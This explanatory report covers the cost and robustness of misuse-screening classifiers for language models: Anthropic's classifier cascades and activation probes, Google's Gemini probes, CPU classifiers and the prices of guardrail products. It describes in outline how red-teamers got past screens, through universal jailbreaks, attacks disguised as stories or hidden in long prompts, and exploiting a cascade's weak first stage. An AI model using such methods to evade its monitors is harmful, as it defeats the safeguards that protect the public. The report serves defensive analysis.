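Retraining one layer detected misuse about as well as a separate model at about a sixth of the cost, and retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The exact saving is uncertain because the true cost of a layer depends on the design of the served model, which Anthropic keeps secret. The researchers call their figures for the probes and the retrained layer illustrative. The cost ranking is more reliable than the figures, since one layer of a large model costs less than a separate model a quarter of its size.

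Cunningham and colleagues also tried cascades, with the full-sized model as the second stage. Using a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage cut computation more than tenfold without making detection significantly worse. Some cascades did slightly better than the full-sized model alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so the first clears some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

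The study's main weakness is that no attacker had adapted to these methods. About 2,500 of the test prompts came from people who had been attacking a different set of classifiers on a different Claude model and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues say a determined attacker might do better, because a probe depends on the activations of the model the attacker is manipulating, and because a prompt that gets past the weak first stage of a cascade never reaches the strong second one. A high score on old attacks can't rule out either problem, so the researchers wanted live red-teaming before anyone used the methods in a product.

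### Reading the question and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported that testing in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They began by attacking the first-generation design again and found a weakness. One classifier checked the question and another checked the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless when read without the other.

They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the question. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them. The provider can store the classifier's work on the prompt instead of repeating it for each batch. The exchange classifier still used 50% more compute than the pair, because it read the answers with a Haiku-sized model and the older system had used a smaller one.

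The researchers then cut the cost in two steps. First, they used a cascade of two language models, in which an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ran after another about a third of its size. Then they replaced the smaller model with a probe. The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

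| System | Cost of screening (first generation = 100) | Serious failures found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The costs in this table are relative to the old screening system, so 3.5 means 3.5% of what the first generation of classifiers cost. That is much less than 3.5% of the cost of serving the query.

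### The arithmetic of the cascade

The cascade formula given earlier, *a* + *p* × *b*, explains most of these savings. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage's cost *a* is about a third of the second stage's cost *b*, and the first stage escalates about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.333*b* + 0.1*b*, or 0.433*b*. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total (0.333 ÷ 0.433), the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

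The cheap classifier therefore accounted for most of the cost. When the first stage costs a third as much as the second, a cascade can save at most two-thirds, however few queries it escalates. This one cut the cost by a factor of 2.3. The table shows a total fall from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4, and the rest of that fall came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues credit the newer second-stage classifier alone with a threefold saving. The table implies a factor nearer 2.3, perhaps because the published shares are rounded.

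Reducing the cost much below 27.8 required a first stage that cost almost nothing. In the formula, if 0.433*b* is 27.8, then *b* is about 64 on the table's scale. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, which matches the last row, so essentially all the remaining cost comes from the second stage.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

Cunningham and colleagues count the operations for a model with 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that uses every layer does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe. The served model itself does 54 billion operations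 per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1%, and the 0.1% in the 2025 study was conservative.

Training a probe to work in the middle of an answer is harder, because each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same innocent sentences before one of them turns dangerous. A probe trained to match the label at every token would learn to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, although nothing in it is harmful.

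The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They then gave the training error at each position *t* a weight of

exp(*z*ₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score, positive if the probe leans towards harmful and negative if it leans towards harmless. Positions that the probe rates as harmless get little weight, so it can pass an innocent opening without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight. That suits the way the system works, since a single flag ends the answer.

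The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller of the two language-model classifiers and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

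Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two language models, probably because the probe's errors overlapped less with the language models' errors than those did with each other. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system therefore adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and compares the total with a threshold, rather than relying on the classifier alone.

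On the recorded attacks, this combination beat the Haiku-based classifier with a hundredth of the compute. On real traffic, it cut compute by a smaller factor, about 18, because the probe escalated 5.5% of queries. Google has also built probes for its Gemini models, so the idea doesn't depend only on Anthropic's results.

### A month of real traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that it scored live traffic alongside the system in use but did not decide what users saw. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the combined score flagged about 500.

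Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's announcement of the new system, compares this 0.05% with the 0.38% of the first study and calls it an 87% drop. The two numbers measure different things, because the 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, in a small sample, under rules about chemical weapons alone. Anthropic's own version of the first-generation system refused 0.073% of queries when the company later ran it on real traffic. The new system refuses about a third fewer than that, but slightly more than either of the two systems in between, so its main advance was in reducing computing overhead.

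### How well the cheap system held up

Cutting the screening overhead by 96% doesn't seem to have let attackers through more often. Red-teamers found 0.019 serious failures per thousand attempts against the first-generation system, 0.009 against both the exchange classifier and the two-model cascade, and 0.005 against the final system.

But the counts are too small to show that the final system is stronger. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures on average, and there would still be one or none by chance about one time in nine. The test conditions also changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions to practise on. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4 and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham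 and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little when comparing the first two systems, because the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is.

The results for how long attackers needed are mixed. Four attacks on the first-generation system got answers to all eight questions at half detail, taking an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own count. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. Serious failures of the two-model cascade took an average of 33 hours to find. The single failure of the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and that attack didn't get answers to all eight questions.

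The bounty programme may not be the best test, either. No participant found a jailbreak that made the two-model cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A state or a well-funded group could presumably do the same, and a few hundred thousand attempts by bounty hunters can't show how long the final system would resist such attackers.

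A successful attack doesn't always give the attacker the model's full capability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks that beat the first-generation classifiers on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. Screening may therefore be useful partly because it forces attackers to use methods that make the answers worse.

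Some of the failures were unrelated to the classifiers. In the first trial, one attack seemed to have succeeded completely until the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The later study lists reliable infrastructure as a separate security requirement. This engineering adds to the cost of screening, but none of the overhead figures include it.

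### From 3.5 to "roughly 1%"

Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0, but doesn't show the calculation. As one check, 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

The agreement may be partly luck. The 23.7% overhead was for Sonnet, and Opus 4 cost five times as much per token. At list prices, the first-generation classifiers would have added less than 5% to the cost of an Opus query, and the new system less than 0.2%. Anthropic may have measured computing directly, which list prices reflect poorly, or its estimate may include costs that the first study left out.

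The percentage overhead depends on which model is being guarded, because the second stage costs about the same for any model. If the system adds 1% to the cost of Opus 4.0, and computing costs follow list prices, it would add about 5% to Sonnet 4.5, the model it ran on in the shadow deployment. The first study's figures instead imply just under 1% for Sonnet. The true figure is probably between the two, and even 5% is about a fifth of the original 23.7%.

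The lower overhead cuts the cost of screening the average Claude.ai exchange in the first study from 1.6 cents to about a twentieth of a cent. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and screening catches 90% of harmful queries, the break-even loss in the decision rule falls from about $1,800 per harmful answer to about $60. A company with much to lose from a weapons scandal would find screening at that cost easy to justify.

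### Since January 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic had put the upgraded system into production, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Its models have since become more capable, and Anthropic has accepted more false positives in response. Its classifiers have an adjustable safety margin, a band of harmless or low-risk requests that they block in case some are worse than they look. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

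Anthropic has been trying to reduce false positives. When the safeguards on Fable 5 flag a biology question, the system switches the user to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, describes the same biological safeguards as on Fable 5 and 5.1, and a temporarily wider margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while the company works on false positives.

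A wider margin doesn't necessarily take more computing. If Anthropic lowers only the threshold for the final score, the system flags more queries but runs the same classifiers on the same traffic. It needs more computing if the probe also escalates more queries. The second stage accounts for nearly all the overhead, so doubling the escalated share from 5.5% to 11% would raise the overhead from about 1% to about 2%. Screening for cybersecurity as well as weapons could have a similar effect if each field needs its own second-stage classifier. A provider could add many such fields before the overhead returned to 23.7%, although each would also add false positives.

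The overhead also rises if the model becomes cheaper to serve but the classifiers don't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If the cost of serving the model also fell by 20% while the cost of the second-stage classifier stayed the same, an overhead of 1% would become 1.25%.

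## Experiments elsewhere: probes on Gemini and classifiers that need no GPU

Anthropic's figure of about 1% comes from one company screening for one kind of harm. Google DeepMind has tested probes on cyber misuse, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart. An engineer checking her own company's network for weaknesses may ask much the same question as someone planning to attack it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that screen prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since used these results to add cyber probes to its products.

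### How Google tested its probes

The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 prompts, almost all of them short, and used other short prompts to set the score at which a probe flags a prompt. They tested the probes on nine kinds of prompt, four of which were missing from the training data. Some test prompts were harmless coding requests, or security questions that only looked like attacks. Others were attacks hidden in long documents, spread over several turns of conversation or disguised as something else. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code.

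To compare classifiers on one scale, the team took a weighted average of their error rates. A percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a point of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as a point of false alarms on security questions. But attacks are rare, so a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt, about 10,000 times as much if one query in 100,000 is an attack.

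Every probe read the activations of a single layer in the middle of the model. The designs differed mainly in how they combined scores for individual tokens into one score for the prompt. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The design the team selected for further tests takes these weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the score. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. After trying about 2,500 designs, AlphaEvolve produced one that also relies on the highest-scoring tokens and is about as accurate as the team's selected design.

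The table shows the results in percent. The three Gemini models classified prompts by following written instructions.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0 | 6 | 0.7 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 13 | 0.2 | 34 |
| Attention probe, trained on long texts too | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 36 |
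| Selected probe | 2.6 | 3 | 1.2 | 42 |
| Attention probe | 3.5 | 88 | 0.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7 | 55 | 0.2 | 42 |
| Plain-average probe | 6.2 | 99 | 0.5 | 48 |
| Running-average probe | 8.6 | 2 | 13.6 | 14 |

The selected probe beat Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models, but not Flash or Pro. It only needs to come close to them to be useful, because it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

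The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks count. In an earlier version of the study, they had a fifth of their later weight, and the same design beat all three language models. But its threshold was then so high that it missed 17% of short, undisguised attacks, compared with 9% in the main results. The team changed the weights because the probes were missing too many attacks.

### The cascade on Gemini

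Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model. The probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and the language model classifies the rest. Anthropic's cascade relies less on its probe, since a second stage checks everything the probe marks as suspicious.

With Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate, but the saving is far too large to be due to chance.

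Its exact size is less clear. In the study's main comparison, the cascade sends 8% of prompts to Flash. By the cascade formula, that should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash on every prompt, unless the prompts it sends are shorter than average. An appendix puts the share at about 3%, which is closer to what a fiftieth of the cost implies. Because Flash is also the model being protected, having it classify every prompt could nearly double the cost of serving. The cascade's overhead would therefore be between 2% and 8%, a little above Anthropic's figure but far below the cost of a full second model.

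### Where the probes failed

Most probes that had trained only on short texts failed on long ones. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, and the plain average missed 99%. The running average, which had worked well in Anthropic's 2025 study, caught 98% of long attacks but also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A prompt of 900,000 tokens gives a probe many chances to find one suspicious passage. Google's versions of the plain and running averages may have been weaker than necessary, because the team had tuned its training methods for larger designs.

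Training on long texts cut the attention probe's misses from 88% to 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. Training is a fixed cost, which a company with Google's traffic could spread over a huge number of queries. It matters more when a team wants to try thousands of designs or has to train new probes for every new model. The selected probe avoids most of this expense because it was trained only on short texts, and it still missed just 3% of long attacks.

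Disguised attacks remain a problem for every classifier in the study. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was at least as harmful as one from a Gemini model without safety training. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks and Flash missed 21%. The running-average probe missed 14%, but it flagged far too much harmless traffic to be usable. On jailbreaks that were already public, the selected probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%.

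Attackers didn't need much skill. Letting the attacking model learn from its failures worked no better than starting afresh, and better instructions raised its success rate from 20% to 26% per attempt. At 26%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed up to 78% of the time. But the repeated failures would leave a record, so a provider has reason to combine cheap checks on single queries with later review of accounts.

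The probes also checked only what users sent, not what the model answered. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Their results support Anthropic's on cost but are much less encouraging about security.

### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

A probe adds little work for GPUs, the expensive chips that run most language models, and some classifiers don't need a GPU at all. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that need a GPU with older methods that run on a standard server processor. The older methods count words and short phrases, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn which combinations appear in attacks. The simplest is a support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each phrase. LightGBM combines many small decision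 trees.

The researchers collected 43,523 prompts, a little over half of them jailbreaks, from nine public sources. In the familiar test, the training and test data both included prompts from all nine. In the unfamiliar test, the researchers trained the classifiers on four sources and tested them on 3,196 attacks from the other five. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

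The last column compares the study's cost estimates with the cheap chat turn used earlier, which costs $260 per million turns.

| Classifier | Cost per million prompts | F1, familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Share of the price of a cheap chat turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | $0.17 | 0.964 | 27% | 0.07% |
| LightGBM | $2.77 | 0.968 | 26% | 1.1% |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters (GPU) | $6.80 | 0.960 | 98% | 2.6% |
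| DeBERTa (GPU) | $7.68 | 0.963 | 48% | 3.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters (GPU) | $13.54 | 0.974 | 67% | 5.2% |

On familiar attacks, LightGBM nearly matched the best GPU model at a fifth of the cost, and the support vector machine did almost as well at an eightieth of the cost. These figures are rough because the team timed one prompt at a time on its own powerful machines, then calculated costs from the rental prices of smaller ones. A busy service would process prompts in groups, which would probably lower costs most for the GPU models. The prompts may also have been shorter than 1,000 tokens.

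Even so, all five cost much less than the $50 per million queries assumed in the earlier examples. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and LightGBM catches 90% of those, its computing pays for itself once the average harmful answer costs the provider 31 cents. That figure excludes false alarms. LightGBM flagged 2.5% of harmless prompts in the familiar test. If each false alarm cost a tenth of a cent, false alarms would cost nine times as much as the computing, and the break-even loss would rise to about $3.

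Running a classifier on ordinary processors also avoids displacing paid queries when GPUs are scarce, so its opportunity cost is close to the processors' rental price. This only works for simple methods. Mamba, for example, took 1.7 seconds per prompt without a GPU and would cost $336 per million prompts.

### Silent failure

The classifiers that need no GPU caught only about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks. A word-counting classifier gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data, so it classifies an attack in new language as harmless. LightGBM labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence.

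This is a serious problem for a cascade, which passes on the prompts that its first stage classifies with low confidence. The study's own cascade starts with a filter that matches fixed patterns, then runs LightGBM, and sends only the uncertain prompts to Mamba. On familiar traffic, 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba. At the study's prices, the cascade would cost about $2.40 per million prompts, roughly a third of the cost of running Mamba on everything. But its F1 was 0.911, lower than that of either LightGBM or Mamba alone, probably because the pattern filter misclassified some prompts, which then never reached the later stages.

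On unfamiliar traffic, the cascade sent 20% of prompts to Mamba and caught 40% of the attacks, compared with 28% without Mamba and 98% with Mamba alone. Majhi and colleagues put the cost of the cascade at $3.58 per million, about half that of Mamba alone. This seems too low, because a prompt that reaches Mamba has already been through LightGBM. Counting both stages brings the cost to about $4.15, 39% less than Mamba alone.

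Mamba's training may partly explain its lead. The same trained version performed well on both tests, and its training data may have included prompts from all nine sources. In a separate experiment, LightGBM scored 0.991 on the unfamiliar attacks, apparently after training on all nine sources. If so, regular retraining on new attacks matters more than the choice of classifier, and retraining is a fixed cost. Mamba also flagged many of the harmless prompts in the unfamiliar test, though there were only 100.

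Results on deliberately misspelled attacks conflict. LightGBM scored 0.948 in the main comparison, far ahead of Gemma, but cascades built on it scored between 0.35 and 0.65 in an appendix. These results are too inconsistent to justify choosing a classifier for its resistance to misspelling.

Free guard models aren't an easy substitute. Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught essentially none of the jailbreaks because its categories cover harmful content rather than attempts to override a model's instructions. Meta's PromptGuard caught 99% of the familiar jailbreaks but flagged about 95% of harmless prompts. A host that runs either model at its default settings could truthfully say it screens every query and still get very little protection.

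### Probes on small models

The second prediction was that screening would be limited where the served model is as small as the classifier. That prediction depended on the classifier being a separate model. A probe reads the served model's own activations, and a smaller model has fewer of them, so the probe needs less compute too.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) tested this on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using probes that learn which tokens and layers to use. The model alone took 26 milliseconds to read a prompt and write one token. Adding a probe raised this to 30–40 milliseconds, depending on the design, while running a separate guard model first raised it to 88–123 milliseconds. The probes needed at most half a gigabyte of extra memory, compared with 16 gigabytes for the largest guard model.

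The largest probe was about as accurate as a guard model with 7 billion parameters, scoring 0.886 to the guard model's 0.889 on a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Like the classifiers in the other studies, it did worse on unfamiliar traffic. On a second collection, it scored 0.845 after training on similar prompts but 0.729 after training on the first collection. The authors warn that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm and that high-risk settings may still need a separate guard model.

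The time measurements overstate the overhead for normal answers because the model wrote only one token. For a provider that processes many queries together, the number of operations is probably a better measure. An 8-billion-parameter guard model needs about twice as many operations to read a 1,000-token prompt as the 3-billion-parameter model needs to read the same prompt and write a 300-token answer. The largest probe has 35 million parameters, so it should need about 1% as many operations as the served model.

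A small host could also build a cascade without a second language model. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a simple probe and add more complex calculations only when its answer is uncertain. On average, this method used only slightly more of the classifier's parameters than the simple probe and performed about as well as running the full calculation every time. They tested the method on four models with up to 30 billion parameters.

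The cost of computing is a weak excuse for hosts of small models to skip screening, though the cost of building and maintaining a probe may be a better one.

### Who can use a probe

A probe needs access to the model's activations. Fireworks could attach one to Kimi K3 because it runs the model on its own chips. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude has no such access, so it must rely on Anthropic's screening or pay for a classifier to process the same text again. The cheapest method is therefore available to hosts, including those with little to lose, but not to the many businesses that buy model outputs from them.

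These businesses can still screen queries, because a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor needs only the text. They also know what their users should be asking about. A travel agency's chatbot can refuse every question about bacteria, so it doesn't have to distinguish students from attackers as a general-purpose host does.

Anyone who has a copy of the model can also recreate its activations from a transcript. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained classifiers on a model's original activations and on activations from altered versions of the same conversation. Classifiers using the original activations scored at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were trained to predict whether a user's hint or a hidden instruction had changed the model's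 answer, so the result may not apply to misuse. Recreating the activations also requires running a model of the same size over the whole conversation again. This could suit an outside auditor of an open-weight model, but it loses the probe's main cost advantage, and outsiders can't do it when the developer keeps the model private.

The main expense for hosts is building a separate probe for each model. A host that offers 50 models needs 50 probes for each kind of harm, while one text classifier can cover all 50 models. But the host can reuse the labelled examples across models, and these are probably the hardest part to obtain, since Google needed security experts to write and label many of its prompts.

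Hosts of the same open-weight model could share a probe. They often run the model with different settings, such as numerical precision, which slightly changes the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under such changes and found that those reading the prompt still worked. A developer could therefore train a probe once and release it with the model, leaving each host with almost nothing to pay. But attackers could also download the probe and practise against it in private.

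### More kinds of harm, longer texts and agents

Adding more probes takes very little extra compute. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 of these small classifiers at once on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter model, and the system still processed 97–98% as much text as before. The classifiers averaged only 80% accuracy on 24 test tasks, so they would flag far too many harmless queries to be used alone for blocking.

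The cost comes from the queries that probes escalate. If a probe for one kind of harm sends 2% of queries to a guard model, and the guard model adds 20% to the cost of serving each query it checks, the total cost of serving rises by 0.4%. Ten such probes that flag different queries would add 4%. A provider could raise the thresholds to keep the total down, but each probe would then miss more harmful queries.

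Long texts have a similar effect, because a guard model's cost rises with the length of the text and longer texts also seem more likely to trigger a probe. Suppose one query in 100 is 100 times as long as the others, and the probe sends 10% of long queries and 5% of short ones to the second stage. The second stage then receives about 5% of queries but 7.5% of the text, so it costs about 50% more than an estimate based on the number of queries.

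At the prices from Anthropic's first study, a guard model that reads everything adds 24% to the cost of one step of an agent's task. That figure ignores the discount on text the agent's model has already read. If the discount cuts the price of 29,000 of the step's 30,000 input tokens by 90%, the step becomes much cheaper, and the same guard model adds 93% to its cost. If the provider also builds the system so that the guard model can store and reuse its own earlier work, the overhead falls to about 15%.

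A probe avoids this problem because it reads each token's activations once, as the model computes them. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies a more elaborate probe for agents. The monitor makes a temporary copy of the model's stored computations, adds a short instruction about what to look for, reads the resulting activations and discards the copy. The model processes only the added instruction, however long the agent's history is.

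False alarms are harder to contain. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's final system, an agent making 100 queries would have about a 5% chance of being flagged at least once if the checks were independent. At the 0.7% rate at which Google's selected probe flagged ordinary coding prompts, the chance would be about 50%. The real figures should be lower because successive steps share most of their text. Even so, flags that are rare enough for chat users to hardly notice could still interrupt a large share of long tasks.

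## Price lists: what a screen costs next to a cheap and an expensive model

A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model can't attach a probe to that model, but it can buy screening by the unit, as it buys the model's answers. Several cloud companies publish prices for both. Developers see these list prices when deciding whether to add a screen, but a list price isn't the same as the provider's cost of serving or screening a query.

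### Amazon's chatbot

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. It also sells Guardrails, a set of filters for the text going into and out of a model. The most relevant to misuse is the content filter, which looks for harmful material and for attempts to override the model's instructions. In August 2026, AWS listed this filter at $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A text unit is a piece of text of up to 1,000 characters.

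AWS gives the example of a customer support chatbot that answers 1,000 queries an hour. The average question has 200 characters and the average answer has 1,500. A question takes up one text unit and an answer two, so the chatbot uses 3,000 units an hour and the content filter costs $0.45 an hour. The total is $0.90 an hour because it includes a second filter that keeps the chatbot off forbidden topics.

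At four characters per token, each query has 50 tokens of input and 375 of output. With prices in dollars per million tokens, 1,000 queries cost

0.05 × input price + 0.375 × output price

Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest models on Bedrock, costs $0.04 for input and $0.08 for output, so an hour of answers costs about 3 cents. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.50 and $33 on Bedrock in August, which made an hour of answers $12.65. The same filter costs 14 times as much as Gemma's answers but less than 4% as much as Sol's.

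Newer models cover much the same range. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November at $8 and $40 (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026), the same prices Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is at the low end. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes it as a high-volume model for jobs such as summarizing and answering simple questions.

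| Served model | Input / output price per million tokens | Serving, per hour | Guardrails content filter, as % of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | $0.04 / $0.08 | $0.03 | 1,400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.19 | 234 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | $0.62 / $1.85 | $0.72 | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3.85 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $7.70 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Bedrock, August) | $5.50 / $33 | $12.65 | 3.6 |
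| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $15.40 | 2.9 |

A service with 10 million such queries a month would pay $4,500 for the content filter. If it used Astra, its answers would cost $154,000, and the filter would add about 3% to the bill. If it used Gemma, its answers would cost $320, and the filter would raise the bill to $4,820.

By the decision rule, the filter is equally worthwhile in both cases. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, it breaks even when each harmful answer would cause a $50 loss. But a developer who chose Gemma to save money is much more likely to object to the filter's cost.

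The gap between cheap and expensive models is probably wider than the table shows, because the example leaves out reasoning. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that developers can't turn off reasoning on that model. If Astra generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, serving would cost $55.40 an hour, and a filter that checked only the question and the visible answer would add 0.8% to that.

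The example also leaves out the instructions that a developer normally sends with every question. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, Gemma's answers would cost 7 cents an hour. The developer wrote the instructions and has no reason to screen them, so the filter would cost about six times as much as the answers, rather than 14 times.

### Three other screens

Google sells a competing product. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, it screens prompts and answers for harmful content, jailbreaks, leaks of private data and malicious links, and works with other companies' models as well as Google's. The first 2 million tokens each month are free, and after that screening costs $0.10 per million tokens. Amazon's chatbot would use up the free allowance in less than five hours and then cost about 4 cents an hour to screen.

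Model Armor combines fixed rules, machine-learning classifiers and reasoning models, apparently in a cascade. If so, its flat price is an average, and customers with ordinary traffic help pay for the closer checks on suspicious text.

A developer can also rent a guard model and write its rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is an open-weight model that takes a policy and a text as input and reasons about whether the text violates the policy. On Bedrock it costs $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, which is more per token than Gemma 4 E2B, the model it might be guarding.

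The cost per query depends on how long the policy is and how much the guard model writes. Suppose the policy has 1,000 tokens, the reasoning and verdict together take 200, and the guard model checks each question and answer in one pass. It then reads 1,425 tokens per query, and an hour of screening costs 14 cents. Half of that pays for reading the same policy 1,000 times, once per query. The cost would fall to about 10 cents if the model wrote only a one-word verdict with no reasoning, and rise to 30 cents if it wrote 1,000 tokens.

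OpenAI also offers developers a free moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts.

The next table gives the price of each screen for an hour of the chatbot's traffic, and that price as a percentage of serving.

| Screen | Price per hour | Gemma 4 E2B | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 |
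|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails content filter | $0.45 | 1,400% | 234% | 12% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.14 | 437% | 73% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Model Armor | $0.04 | 133% | 22% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four products screen for different things, and a cheap one is poor value if it misses most attacks. Their ranking by price also changes with the length of the text. The guard model's policy and reasoning add the same cost to a short exchange as to a long one, so the guard model costs less than Model Armor on exchanges of more than about 3,700 tokens.

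Developers can also combine screens. OpenAI suggests using its scores to route suspicious requests for review. If a developer ran the free endpoint on every query and sent one in twenty to Guardrails, the Guardrails bill would fall from 45 cents an hour to just over 2 cents. That would be 70% of the cost of serving on Gemma and 12% on Luna.

### The price at which a screen matters

OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output as for input on the current models in the first table. At that ratio, an hour of the chatbot's answers costs 1.925 times the input price per million tokens. Screening therefore costs as much as serving when the input price equals the screen's hourly price divided by 1.925. At ten times that input price, screening adds 10% to the cost of serving.

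| Screen | Adds 10% when the served model costs (input / output) | Adds 100% when the served model costs (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails content filter | $2.34 / $11.69 | $0.23 / $1.17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.73 / $3.63 | $0.07 / $0.36 |
| Model Armor | $0.22 / $1.10 | $0.02 / $0.11 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Never | Never |

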